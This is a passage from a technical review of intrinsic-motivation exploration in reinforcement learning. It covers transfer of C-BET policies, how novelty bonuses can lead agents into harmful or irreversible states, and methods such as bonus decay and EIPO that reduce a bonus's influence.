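However, the agents in this comparison differ in reward as well as in bias. An agent that learns from scratch keeps receiving its intrinsic reward while it learns the task, whereas a transfer agent receives only the extrinsic reward. If f_i is close to random, the transfer agent has lost the intrinsic bonus and gained almost nothing, which would be enough to explain a slower start. Parisi and colleagues list no baseline that learns from extrinsic reward alone, so their results cannot separate the effect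 of the bias from that of the missing bonus.

The result for the visit-count method, Count, is closer to the failure in the calculation. Count had learned a useful exploration policy, at least for familiar environments. It could solve MultiRoom-N6, where the agent has 120 steps to pass through six rooms with unlocked doors, when trained from scratch but not after transfer. C-BET transferred successfully to the same task, so the task can be solved with a fixed bias. The same confound applies here, because Count also kept its bonus when trained from scratch.

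A separate experiment shows how a habit from pre-training can interfere with a later task. To test whether random events would distract C-BET, Parisi and colleagues pre-trained agents in a chain of seven small rooms, with and without a ball in the first room. The ball changed colour at random whenever the agent used the drop action, even from another room. The researchers then measured how often the resulting policies reached the goal in the ten transfer tasks, before any training on extrinsic rewards. The table shows results for the agents whose counts they reset at random during pre-training.

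| Reward | Pre-training | Forward | Toggle | Drop | Success in new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-BET | No ball | 48.6% | 26.1% | 6.0% | 11.4% |
| C-BET | Ball | 48.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.8% |
| Count | No ball | 33.2% | 29.0% | 5.6% | 9.7% |
| Count | Ball | 42.3% | 6.8% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

As expected, both policies used the drop action more often after training with the ball, and C-BET's success rate fell slightly. Count's success rate nearly doubled, even though more than a fifth of its actions were now drops. Parisi and colleagues attribute this to the toggle action. The pre-training rooms had contained nothing to pick up, so opening and closing doors was the only interesting thing to do, and Count had learned to do it too much. Training with the ball happened to correct this.

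Toggling too often wastes steps, and toggling an open door closes it. But Count also moved forward more after training with the ball, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from toggling less. Without the random resets, all the policies were close to random, and none succeeded in more than 6% of episodes.

Another reward tested in the paper produced an even more lopsided policy. It counted only changes, not states, and measured them in the agent's own view instead of the panorama. Turning always changes that view, whereas other actions may do nothing, so 70% of the policy's actions were turns and only 1.2% were toggles. Even with the panorama, counting only changes gave an average success rate of 18%, compared with 34% for the full C-BET reward.

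The reverse problem occurred in MultiRoom-N12-S10, the task that no method learned, where the untrained task network disrupted a helpful exploration bias. The task has a longer chain of rooms and a limit of 240 steps. C-BET's exploration policy sometimes reached the goal before task training began, but according to Parisi and colleagues, the random initial values of f_e then interfered with it.

Small disturbances could be enough to delay the first reward over such a distance. If a task needs 100 correct choices in a row, an agent that makes each with probability 0.95 succeeds about once in 170 episodes, and one that makes each with probability 0.90 succeeds about once in 38,000. These figures are again illustrative. The paper reports no run with f_e starting at zero, which would have tested the explanation directly.

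Robots that learn a correction to a fixed policy face the same difficulty. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that such a system can adapt only through the correction, which starts from random values.

A small rerun of C-BET offers some support for the idea that early success determines how fast the agent learns. Arapu's bachelor's thesis, *Sparse Rewards Reinforcement Learning*, compared the original with a version that multiplies the intrinsic reward by a slowly growing factor instead of resetting the counts. After pre-training in three environments, the modified version reached the goal of the Unlock task more often before task training and then learned the task faster. In two harder tasks, the returns of every method rose and collapsed erratically, and Arapu suspects that the agents forgot good policies they had learned. Each result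 comes from a single transfer run with half the original amount of pre-training, so it is hard to separate the effect of the bias from chance.

### A delay with DreamerV3

*World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Ferrao and Cunha) gives the clearest report of a delay after transfer. A DreamerV3 agent explored DoorKey for one million steps with the C-BET reward and then trained on Unlock for another million. Its return was close to zero for the first 200,000 steps on Unlock, while an IMPALA agent that went through the same two phases had a higher return. DreamerV3 then recovered and overtook IMPALA.

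Ferrao and Cunha suggest that the behaviour C-BET encourages in DreamerV3 may not match the goals of the MiniGrid task. The pattern is consistent with a fixed bias that f_e eventually overcomes, but the experiment can't establish this. Limited computing power allowed only one transfer run for each algorithm and environment. The error bars show variation across eight evaluation episodes of that one agent, so they don't show whether a second agent would also have been delayed.

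The transfer experiment also had no control without transfer. The second copy of DreamerV3 starts the new task with an untrained world model and policy, so it might have needed 200,000 steps or more to learn Unlock even without f_i. Ferrao and Cunha trained DreamerV3 from scratch on the same task in a separate experiment, but they do not compare its early progress with the transfer agent's.

The learning curves were smoothed with a rolling average over 200,000 steps, exactly as long as the reported delay. Since returns in Unlock are never negative, a smoothed value near zero rules out a long period of success within that window. However, the smoothing blurs when the recovery began.

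Misalignment would also be surprising because exploring DoorKey should be nearly ideal preparation for Unlock. Ferrao and Cunha base their explanation partly on training from scratch, where adding the C-BET reward lowered DreamerV3's MiniGrid returns and made them more variable across five runs. But that agent was maximising the sum of the task and C-BET rewards, which can change the best policy, so its lower returns do not show that a fixed bias caused the delay after transfer.

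The same method did not cause a delay in Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools to earn 22 achievements. DreamerV3 outperformed IMPALA there throughout the transfer run. A delay evidently depends on the combination of environment, algorithm and exploration policy, although one run of each is not enough to tell which matters most.

### Which kinds of exploration transfer well

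*Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) compares eleven exploration methods on five transfer problems, using the same learning algorithm, PPO, for all of them. Each agent learned a task, and then the environment changed without warning. In one gridworld, for example, a different key now opened the door. The experimenters recorded how many steps each agent needed to reach 95% of its best performance before and after the change.

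The most consistent methods added randomness or explicitly rewarded diverse experience. NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights, was slow to learn the first gridworld task but quick to adapt. Curiosity was quick to learn the first task but slow to adapt. Its bonus mainly rewards changes that the agent's own actions cause, and *Is Exploration All You Need?* suggests that this makes an agent less likely to notice other changes in its environment. In a task where deadly lava became harmless and opened a shorter route, some methods never found it.

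C-BET might share Curiosity's weakness, because its reward also concentrates on changes. However, the agents in this experiment had no frozen exploration policy. They learned from task rewards from the start and could keep adjusting their whole policy after the change. The measure of adaptation speed also leaves out agents that never recovered, because it counts only runs that learned both tasks. In simulated robot control, the pattern reversed, and agents that learned the first task quickly also tended to adapt quickly.

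Earlier policies can also help an agent explore. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reviews an experiment that replaced the random exploration at the start of each new task with policies from earlier tasks. This improved learning on average, but the benefit varied between pairs of tasks. The earlier policies were trained on task rewards, so the result is only indirect evidence about policies learned from intrinsic rewards alone.

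Better training will not always solve the problem, because the bonus itself may reward the wrong behaviour. The alarm example from Viteri and colleagues showed this for bonuses based on counts and surprise. They found similar failures with several other objectives, including one that rewards the agent for visiting a wide spread of states. In a three-state example, every policy that maximises it goes to a state that it enters at random and stays there, although another action would have revealed how the environment works.

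Even rewarding an agent for changing its beliefs can lead it to choose the less informative option. In another of their examples, sixteen equally likely worlds differ in four hidden bits. One option reveals all four bits at once, and the other reveals only three, one at a time. The reward for each observation is the total absolute change in the probabilities the agent assigns to the worlds. Learning all four bits at once earns 1.875, while learning three separately earns 1 each, for a total of 3 without discounting, so the agent prefers the second option. Information gain, which measures the reduction in uncertainty, correctly gives the first option the higher reward, 4 bits to 3.

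For a finite set of possible worlds, Viteri and colleagues prove that a strict improvement in exploration always increases total information gain, if the agent initially considers every world possible. Even so, in some environments no exploration policy suits every later task. In one of their examples, the agent's first action reveals one of two hidden bits and makes the other permanently inaccessible, before the agent knows which bit its task depends on. A policy that always reads the first bit is useless for a task that depends on the second, and a policy that chooses at random misses the relevant bit half the time.

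### When irrelevant states are worth visiting

Time spent away from the reward may still be useful. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) argue that training on states irrelevant to the current task can help an agent generalise. They studied agents that train on a limited set of environments and then must perform in new ones without further learning.

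The simplest example is a cross-shaped gridworld in which the agent must move from the end of one arm to the centre. Each of the four training versions has its own starting arm and background colour. An agent that only follows the shortest routes can learn to choose its action by the colour, because each colour always goes with the same correct move. It then solves all four versions but fails when the background is white. If it also trains from the other arms of each version, colour no longer predicts the right action, so it has to learn to use its position instead.

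However, adding more exploratory experience can make an agent's value estimates less accurate. This happened in a gridworld of four connected rooms when Weltevrede and colleagues added some random transitions to the experience of an agent that learns Q-values, although its performance in new environments improved slightly. An exploratory action often leads to a state where the agent has never tried the action its own policy would choose next, so its estimate of the value of continuing isn't based on experience. A method that explored throughout training covered more of the environment than the method they propose but generalised less well.

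The Explore-Go method begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration of random length. The agent then treats wherever it has ended up as the start of the task, and the task policy learns only from what happens afterwards. In the four-room gridworld, agents trained on 200 environments performed better in 200 others with Explore-Go, but they learned more slowly, and with PPO they performed worse in the training environments. Explore-Go also helped in a first-person maze.

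These results weaken the case for judging exploration only by how soon it finds the first reward. A designer who needs an agent for many similar environments may reasonably accept a delay in each training environment. But the agent benefits only if it eventually learns the task, and Weltevrede and colleagues did not test sparse rewards that a biased policy almost never reaches. Explore-Go also stops following its exploration policy before the task policy takes over, whereas in C-BET, f_i continues to influence every action, including those just before the goal.

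## How curiosity leads agents into harmful states

More training can make up for slow reward discovery, but it cannot repair damage the agent has already done. Here, a harmful state is one that damages the agent or its surroundings, ends the episode badly or cannot be undone. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge the danger outside gridworlds, writing that "autonomous cars cannot run over pedestrians just for the sake of curiosity". They don't explain how a policy that seeks rare changes could cause such harm, but the design of their method suggests an answer.

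### How a hazard becomes attractive

In a hypothetical example, a C-BET agent pre-trains in rooms with doors, a glass vase and a strip of lava. (The rooms Parisi and colleagues used had no such hazards.) Research on safe reinforcement learning usually marks harm with a *cost*, a signal separate from the reward, such as 1 for each collision. C-BET has no such signal, so it rewards breaking a vase as much as opening a door if the two are equally rare.

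Breaking a vase will often be rarer than opening a door, because an agent can open and close the door many times in an episode but can break the vase only once. Suppose that since the last count reset the agent has opened the door forty times and broken the vase four times, and that each resulting state has the same count as the change that produced it. The agent earned 1/(40 + 40) = 0.0125 for the fortieth opening and 1/(4 + 4) = 0.125 for the fourth breakage. Other things being equal, a reward for rare changes therefore favours changes that the agent cannot reverse. Entering lava similarly stays rare because it ends the episode.

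Count resets renew the reward for breaking vases, just as they do for interacting with keys and doors. In the C-BET experiments, each count had a 0.001 probability of resetting at every step. Once both counts are back at zero, the next broken vase earns the full reward of 0.5 again.

Transfer then carries this preference, frozen in f_i, into an environment where harm matters. Suppose f_i gives toggling the vase a logit 2 higher than each of two alternatives, and f_e starts at zero. When the agent first faces the vase, it has a 0.79 probability of breaking it, however large the penalty. The task policy can learn to oppose f_i only from the penalty, which comes after the vase is broken.

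In Lava Gap, the agent may at first get no signal to avoid the lava, because dying and running out of time both earn zero. Until the agent first reaches the goal, dying is no worse than V_e predicts, so an agent biased towards the lava could die in episode after episode without any correction. Once it has reached the goal a few times, V_e becomes positive and dying becomes worse than predicted.

All this assumes that f_i responds to the hazard as it did in pre-training. If the agent has never encountered lava, its response depends on how the network generalises from other objects, which is hard to predict.

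Other exploration methods also fail to distinguish harmful states from safe ones. A common approach maximises the entropy of the agent's visits, which means spreading them as evenly as possible over all states and actions. If 5 out of 100 state-action pairs are harmful, a perfectly even spread puts the agent in them 5% of the time, regardless of the designer's intended limit. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) note in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* that such methods cannot guarantee that the agent will respect safety limits unless the designer adds them as constraints.

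### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues trained agents with RND on Atari games. Once an agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often kept playing with potentially dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Agents behaved similarly in Pitfall!, another Atari game with sparse rewards. Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that because dangerous states are difficult to reach, they may be rarer in the agent's past experience than safer ones.

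The exploration bonus recorded during one episode fits this explanation. In that episode, the agent passed through 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time. Many peaks in the bonus coincided with danger, including four lost lives and eight narrow escapes from an enemy. Others came when the agent passed a difficult obstacle or picked up an object. A narrow escape can evidently raise the bonus just as a useful discovery does.

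The observation is informal, since Burda and colleagues did not report how often agents behaved this way or how often they died from it. The agents were also still receiving the bonus, so this was not an example of transfer. They sought out danger, but to keep jumping over a skull, they also had to learn not to touch it.

### When death is boring

Other curious agents learned to stay alive. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. They also removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent that earned 1 for every step alive and 0 on death would get a high score just by prolonging the game. Without the signal, death was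 just another transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

Dying usually earned the agent little curiosity reward, because it returned the agent to the beginning of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, a partly demolished wall kept producing new patterns, while running out of lives restored the familiar full wall. The agent therefore tried to keep the ball in play. With one way of representing the screen, curious agents scored higher than random players in 75% of the Atari games, although they never trained on the score.

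The study suggests that much of this success comes from game designers, who tend to put new sights along the path to a high score. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones. Households and factories aren't designed so that accidents offer little novelty, so success in games is weak evidence that curious agents would avoid harm there.

The two observations are compatible. A curious agent is drawn to a skull as long as it survives the encounter, but it has little reason to die if death leads to a familiar state. Whether the agent only approaches a hazard or also enters it should therefore depend on what happens after it enters.

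### How much survival has to pay

We can use C-BET's reward to estimate roughly when dying would earn an agent more than staying alive. In C-BET, unlike in the curiosity study, death ends the bonuses, and the discount factor γ_i is 0.99. If a lethal state and the change that produces it are both new, entering the state earns 0.5 and then nothing. Staying alive and earning x per step indefinitely is worth x/(1 − 0.99) = 100x. Death is therefore the better choice only if x is below 0.005.

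The bonus falls to 0.005 when the two counts add up to 200. An agent that only turns on the spot reaches that total in fewer than 200 steps, because turning never changes the panorama. An agent with unopened doors and boxes around it would usually earn far more. The bonus for dying also shrinks with repetition. The tenth death since the last reset earns only 1/(10 + 10) = 0.05, so survival then needs to yield just 0.0005 per step. A C-BET agent should therefore learn to avoid death in pre-training unless it has almost nothing else to explore.

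The deterrent is weaker if death costs the agent fewer bonuses:

| What follows the new state | Value of the lost bonuses | Entering it pays if x is below |
|---|---|---|
| The episode ends, and could have gone on indefinitely | 100x | 0.005 |
| The agent restarts and loses 50 steps of bonuses | 39.5x | 0.013 |
| The episode ends, with only 10 steps left | 9.6x | 0.052 |
| The agent carries on as before | 0 | It always pays |

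Burda and colleagues used restarting in their RND experiments, letting the intrinsic return continue past the end of the game. In their example, a player named Alice attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If a game over reduced all her future rewards to zero, she might become too cautious, although all she loses is the time it takes to play through the opening again. Agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms with this setting, but it also reduced how much intrinsic return they lost by dying.

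The last row describes the vase. The agent collects 0.5 for breaking it and loses no later reward, so the need to survive does not deter it. The same is true of much of the harm a designer would want to prevent, such as damage to property or injury to a bystander, because it need not interrupt the agent's exploration.

The calculation assumes an agent that maximises its discounted bonus exactly and can tell when a state is new. A real policy doesn't observe the counts, so it learns from bonuses averaged over many different histories. Any caution it learns also depends on its experience in pre-training. If lava ended episodes there, f_i may steer the agent away from lava in the new environment too. But if lava was harmless in pre-training, or the agent never encountered it, f_i won't have learned to avoid it.

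### Small risks at every step

The prospect of death also does little to deter an agent from risks that are small at each step. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can stay in a safe room that gives a reward of x per step, or in a room with a skull that gives y per step but carries a 1% chance of death per step. The 99% chance of survival acts as a second discount factor, so the room with the skull is worth y/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50y. The safe room is worth 100x, so the agent should choose the skull if its reward is more than about twice as large. The agent's chance of dying within 100 steps is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

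An agent that behaves this way is maximising its reward correctly. It values near-term reward much more than distant reward, and a 1% risk of death leaves most of its expected near-term reward intact. This may help explain the dancing with skulls, although those agents' actual risk of death is unknown.

Small risks matter during transfer too, because a softmax policy never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. Suppose an agent spends 1,000 steps next to a hazard, and one of its two actions leads into it. To keep the total risk below 1%, the probability of that action must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per step, so its logit must be at least about 11.5 lower than the other action's. If f_i favours the hazardous action by 2, f_e has to learn a difference of about 13.5 in the opposite direction. The last part of this correction is the slowest, because the agent learns from its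 mistakes and by then makes very few.

### Mistakes without a second chance

Learning by trial and error assumes that the agent survives its errors, as it does in a simulator, where a new episode begins. Much of reinforcement learning theory similarly assumes *ergodicity*, meaning that from any state, some policy can reach any other state with probability 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that such an environment contains no real danger, since the agent can recover from every mistake. They ask what happens to an agent that explores thoroughly when this assumption is removed.

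The agent acts forever in an environment that need not restart, and receives rewards between 0 and 1. The environment can be any whose probabilities a computer could calculate. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, its value approaches the best value still attainable from its current position, with probability 1. This standard is modest in one respect, because an agent in a trap can meet it by doing as well as possible from there. A weaker version requires only that the average shortfall over time approach zero.

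The theorem also rests on the No Heaven Assumption, that no sequence of actions in the true environment brings near-maximal rewards forever. Under these assumptions, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either see the event happen or lose access to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" means that, after some point, it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself with even a small fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues consider this a serious loss of capacity for an advanced agent in the real world, though not for a chess program. They prove a similar but slightly weaker result for the weaker standard.

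The proof depends on showing that the agent must try everything. Suppose the agent has entered a tunnel ten times and will never enter it again, although it often has the chance. Its experience is consistent with the true environment, but also with one in which an eleventh visit brings maximal rewards forever. To be optimal in every computable environment, it must do well in that one too, so it cannot stop after ten visits. The same argument applies to any number of visits and any computable plan, so the agent tries each plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If a plan is fatal with a probability of at least ε each time, the chance of surviving m attempts is at most (1 − ε)^m. With ε at 1%, this upper limit is about 5% after 300 attempts, and it approaches zero as m grows.

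One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though he realised he might be missing a great opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to find out whether such an opportunity existed.

The theorem does not show that practical agents will destroy themselves. It applies to any method that explores enough to be optimal in every computable environment, whether or not the method uses intrinsic rewards, but neither C-BET nor the other methods described so far have that guarantee. The theorem also gives no time scale, so the agent might survive for longer than anyone would use it.

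An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. In another of the paper's examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever, which the agent initially considers 50% likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action gives 0 forever rises to 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. An agent that weighs these probabilities correctly stops exploring, even though it may be missing a better reward. Cohen and colleagues regard this as reasonable, given what their theorem shows would happen if the agent kept exploring.

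A frozen exploration bias stays the same whether or not another attempt is worthwhile. If the combined logits stay within fixed limits, every action keeps some positive minimum probability δ, so a fatal sequence of k actions has a probability of at least δ^k whenever the agent can start it. If such opportunities keep recurring and the environment never restarts, the agent eventually dies with probability 1. The softmax function guarantees this even without f_i, but f_i can make the fatal sequence much more or less likely, and so change how long the agent is likely to survive.

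Transfer adds to the danger if the agent is pre-trained in a simulator but performs the task outside it. An agent that dies during pre-training loses at most the rest of the episode, but outside the simulator it may not be able to restart.

One way to avoid traps is to require that the agent can get back. In a gridworld in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), an agent under the strictest version of this requirement does not risk moving east, where the exploration bonuses are much higher, but it does under a looser version. The strict agent can also be too cautious, as it may rule out a safe move because it doesn't yet have enough information.

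An agent that knows nothing about its environment can't judge whether it will be able to get back from a state it enters. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes that the designer can supply at least one initial safe policy, perhaps from a simulator or from demonstrations, and calls ensuring safety without any prior knowledge "unrealistic". An exploration policy that has learned only from novelty cannot serve as this initial policy, because its training gave it no information about safety.

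### Measurements of harm

The experiments below show how curious agents behave around hazards and how some kinds of pre-training affect safety. None of them transfers a frozen exploration policy, learned without a cost signal, to a hazardous task and measures the harm it causes.

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) counted agents' deaths in a gridworld with lava, walls and patches of slippery ice. The agents had no task and received intrinsic rewards for novelty, for information gain (improving their model of the environment) or for empowerment (having control over what happens next). In the first simulation, each agent had five runs of 10,000 steps and used a table of positions and directions instead of a neural network.

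The agent that sought information gain discovered the most states but often died. It kept trying to predict its slides on the ice, which were random, and slipped into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent that received the sum of the two rewards explored most of the map and discovered more states per death. When Mantiuk and colleagues repeated the experiment with DreamerV3 over a million steps, combining the rewards had a similar but smaller effect.

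Unlike the broken vase, the lava did not attract the agent, so making it less novel would not have prevented these deaths. Avoiding danger can also mean missing useful knowledge. In the alarm example from Viteri and colleagues, every policy that maximises long-run empowerment skips the inspection, because inspecting would permanently switch off a display that the agent can control. The agent then loses the information from the inspection, which may be just as hard to recover.

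Mantiuk and colleagues also tested transfer. They pre-trained DreamerV3 agents with intrinsic rewards alone in four types of gridworld, each either harmful or harmless and either deterministic or random. The harmful ones contained lava or balls that reduced the reward. They then put the agents in new gridworlds of similar types with only task rewards. Novelty and information gain worked better in the deterministic worlds, and empowerment worked better in the random ones. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as either part alone.

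This comes close to a direct test, but the transfer results are reported as returns, which combine penalties for harm with rewards for success at the task. An agent that often reaches the goal and sometimes gets hurt could have the same return as one that does neither. The new worlds also resembled those from pre-training, so the experiment does not test states that become harmful only after transfer.

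*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) did measure costs after pre-training, using simulated robots that had to reach a target while avoiding hazards. Two standard algorithms that try to keep costs below a limit first learned to explore, with a reward for moving as far as possible at each step, and then trained on the task. Although the agents received the cost signal during pre-training, over ten runs of each algorithm it did not make them safer on the task than learning from scratch, and it may have made them less safe. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agents had difficulty adapting to the new reward. However, training on the task could change their whole policy, whereas C-BET would have kept the exploration part frozen.

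The later tests of C-BET do not settle the question. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* transferred exploration policies to Crafter, where an episode ends only when the agent's health runs out. The paper could therefore have compared how long agents survived with and without a transferred policy, but it evaluates them only by their returns.

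## Changing the weight of exploration while the task is learned

If an exploration policy suits a task badly, a designer can keep it and reduce its influence. It is hard to know when to do so, because until the agent finds some reward, a misleading exploration policy looks the same as a helpful one that needs more time.

### Shrinking the transferred logits

Parisi and colleagues suggest the rule σ(α·f_i + f_e), with α falling during training. The weight α scales every preference in f_i, so a preference of 2 logits becomes 1 logit when α is 0.5. In the chain of five choices, if f_i is wrong at every choice and f_e is still zero, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 cuts the average wait for a first success from about 41,500 episodes to 711.

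| α | Average episodes per success, f_i always wrong | Average episodes per success, f_i always right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41,500 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 4,950 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 711 | 4.8 |
| 0.25 | 130 | 11 |
| 0 | 32 | 32 |

Here, halving α adds about three episodes to the wait when the bias is helpful and removes more than 40,000 when it is harmful. If f_i is entirely right in 999 of a thousand tasks and entirely wrong in one, a constant α of 0.5 cuts the average wait from 43 episodes to 5.5. The added wait with a helpful bias grows with the length of the chain, and with twenty choices the wait rises from 13 episodes to about 530.

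A single weight also weakens f_i equally where it is right and where it is wrong. Suppose f_i is wrong at two of the five choices. At full strength, the average wait is then 103 episodes. The best constant weight, about 0.2, reduces the wait to 29 episodes, barely better than the 32 without any bias. Removing f_i at only the two choices where it is wrong would reduce the wait to 6, but the designer would have to know which two they are.

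Decay gradually reduces the influence of f_i, but its success depends heavily on the schedule. Suppose f_i is always wrong, f_e stays at zero until the first success, and α falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 1,000 episodes. The agent then has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once by about episode 680. It would reach that chance by episode 22 without any bias, and only by about episode 28,800 with the bias at full strength. If the decay takes 100,000 episodes instead, the agent reaches it at about episode 14,000. The designer has to choose the length of the decay before knowing how hard the reward is to find.

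This kind of schedule depends only on elapsed time, so α falls whether or not the agent has found a reward. This is risky when f_i is helpful and the task is long. In the chain of twenty choices, the agent succeeds about once in 13 episodes when α is 1 and about once in a million when α is 0. If α reaches 0 before f_e has learned from the early successes, the agent must search for the reward as if it were learning from scratch.

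Decay can also undo success the agent has already achieved. Suppose f_i favours the right action by 2 logits at each of five choices and f_e has learned to add 1 more. The agent then reaches the goal in 78% of episodes. If α drops to 0 and f_e stays the same, the rate falls to 21%. Decay helps when f_i favours the wrong action. If f_i favours it by 2 logits and f_e has learned to favour the right action by 4, removing f_i raises the probability of the right action from 0.88 to 0.98. In both cases f_e has to keep adapting while α changes, and a slow decay gives it more time to do so.

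Changing the weight during learning does little to keep the agent out of harmful states. A decay schedule applies f_i at full strength at the start, before f_e has learned anything about the hazard. In the earlier vase example, the agent breaks the vase at its first encounter with probability 0.79 if α is 1, 0.58 if α is 0.5 and 0.33 if α is 0.

### Shrinking an intrinsic reward

Decaying λ in the summed reward r_e + λ·r_i also helps because this bonus can change which policy is best. Watching the flickering lamp forever was worth 2, while reaching the goal was worth 1. Once λ falls below half its starting value, going to a nearby goal becomes the better choice. But by then the agent has had a lot of practice at watching the lamp, and it still has to discover the goal.

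Some exploration bonuses fade without a schedule. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that bonuses for information gain converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about how the environment works. This removes the risk of a permanent distraction. However, the bonus depends on what the agent knows about the environment rather than on its progress on the task, so it could last a long time in a large building full of irrelevant rooms.

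The same paper points out that maximising the sum amounts to maximising extrinsic reward under the constraint that the agent collects at least a set amount of intrinsic reward. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) constrains extrinsic return instead, letting the agent pursue the bonus only as long as it gives up none of that return.

### Letting the task return set the weight

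Their algorithm, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), trains two policies at once. The mixed policy π_{E+I} learns from both rewards, and the extrinsic policy π_E is there to show how much the agent could earn from the task alone. If J_E is a policy's expected extrinsic return and J_{E+I} its expected return from the summed reward, the problem is

maximise J_{E+I}(π_{E+I}) subject to J_E(π_{E+I}) = max J_E(π_E)

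Nobody knows the maximum on the right in advance, so EIPO uses the current π_E as an estimate. It replaces the constraint with a multiplier η, which sets a price on falling short. The mixed policy then in effect maximises

(1 + η)·r_e + λ·r_i

The bonus therefore has a relative weight of λ/(1 + η). This is two thirds of λ at the starting η of 0.5, and would be one fifth of λ at an η of 4.

Training alternates between two stages. In one, the mixed policy collects experience and the algorithm improves π_E, which can learn from rewards that only a curious agent would have found. In the other, π_E collects experience and the algorithm improves the mixed policy. EIPO changes stage when the current objective stops improving, because changing at every iteration gave worse results. After each stage that trains the mixed policy, it updates the multiplier:

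η ← η − step size × (J_E(π_{E+I}) − J_E(π_E))

EIPO raises η, which reduces the weight of the bonus, when the mixed policy gets less task reward than π_E, and lowers η when it gets more. Estimating one policy's return from the other's experience works only if the two behave similarly, so EIPO also limits how far each update can move them apart.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a small navigation task. The agent gets an extrinsic reward of 1 for every step it spends at a goal at the top of the map. Dots appear along a corridor at the bottom, in new random positions in every episode, so they keep producing an RND bonus. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards chased the dots and did worse than one trained on the extrinsic reward alone. EIPO did better than both over five runs. Its η fell for about the first half-million steps, levelled off as the agent began to find the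 goal, and rose after about a million steps, which shifted weight from the dots to the goal.

The early fall in η is a little puzzling. If neither policy has earned any reward, both returns are zero, the constraint holds trivially, and η should not change. Occasional rewards or errors in the estimate could explain the fall. Either way, the constraint cannot correct a distraction until one of the policies finds some reward, so in a task with very sparse rewards EIPO at first behaves much like any agent trained on a summed reward.

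The main test covered 61 Atari games, with at least five runs of each method per game. Chen and colleagues measured how likely a run of one method was to outscore a run of another on the same game, counting ties as half. RND beat extrinsic-only training with a probability of 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so the bonus did not help over the whole set of games. EIPO with the RND bonus beat extrinsic-only training with a probability of 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67) and a linear decay of λ with a probability of 0.59.

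The average scores in individual games vary much more than these figures suggest:

| Game | Extrinsic reward only | RND | RND with linear decay | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,452 | 1,146 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 11,035 | 4,929 |

In James Bond, the bonus seriously distracted the agent, and decay and EIPO each recovered most or all of the lost score. In Gopher, where the bonus more than doubled the score, EIPO lost the entire gain. The columns may differ partly because the decay and EIPO agents normalised the scale of the extrinsic reward and the plain RND agent did not.

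Two further comparisons suggest that the constraint itself matters. Chen and colleagues tried several fixed values of λ in each of a few games, and none matched EIPO consistently. They also tested a method that keeps a bonus-driven policy close to an extrinsic one without the constraint. Measured against extrinsic-only training, this method did no better than RND with normalised extrinsic rewards. In most games η rose over time, consistent with a decay schedule, but in some it fell. In Carnival, it fell late in training while the score jumped.

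EIPO was less reliable when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with the Curiosity bonus in six games, keeping the same starting η and step size. In Kaboom, the screen flashes bright colours when the player dies, so Curiosity gives a high bonus for dying. EIPO reduced the resulting loss of score but did not eliminate it. In Enduro, where the bonus and the task reward conflicted even more, EIPO did poorly because it could not switch the bonus off completely. The bonus's weight, λ/(1 + η), shrinks as η grows but never reaches zero.

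All these agents learned from scratch, and none had a frozen exploration policy. A designer could use a similar comparison to adjust α, lowering it whenever an agent without f_i earns more reward than an agent with f_i, but this would require training a second agent.

### Bonuses that cannot change the best policy

The conversion method that Forbes and colleagues developed removes the conflict between the two rewards in a different way. It keeps the bonus but makes sure that no policy can profit from it overall. The idea comes from potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ and pays the agent for the discounted change in potential:

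F_t = γ·Φ_{t+1} − Φ_t

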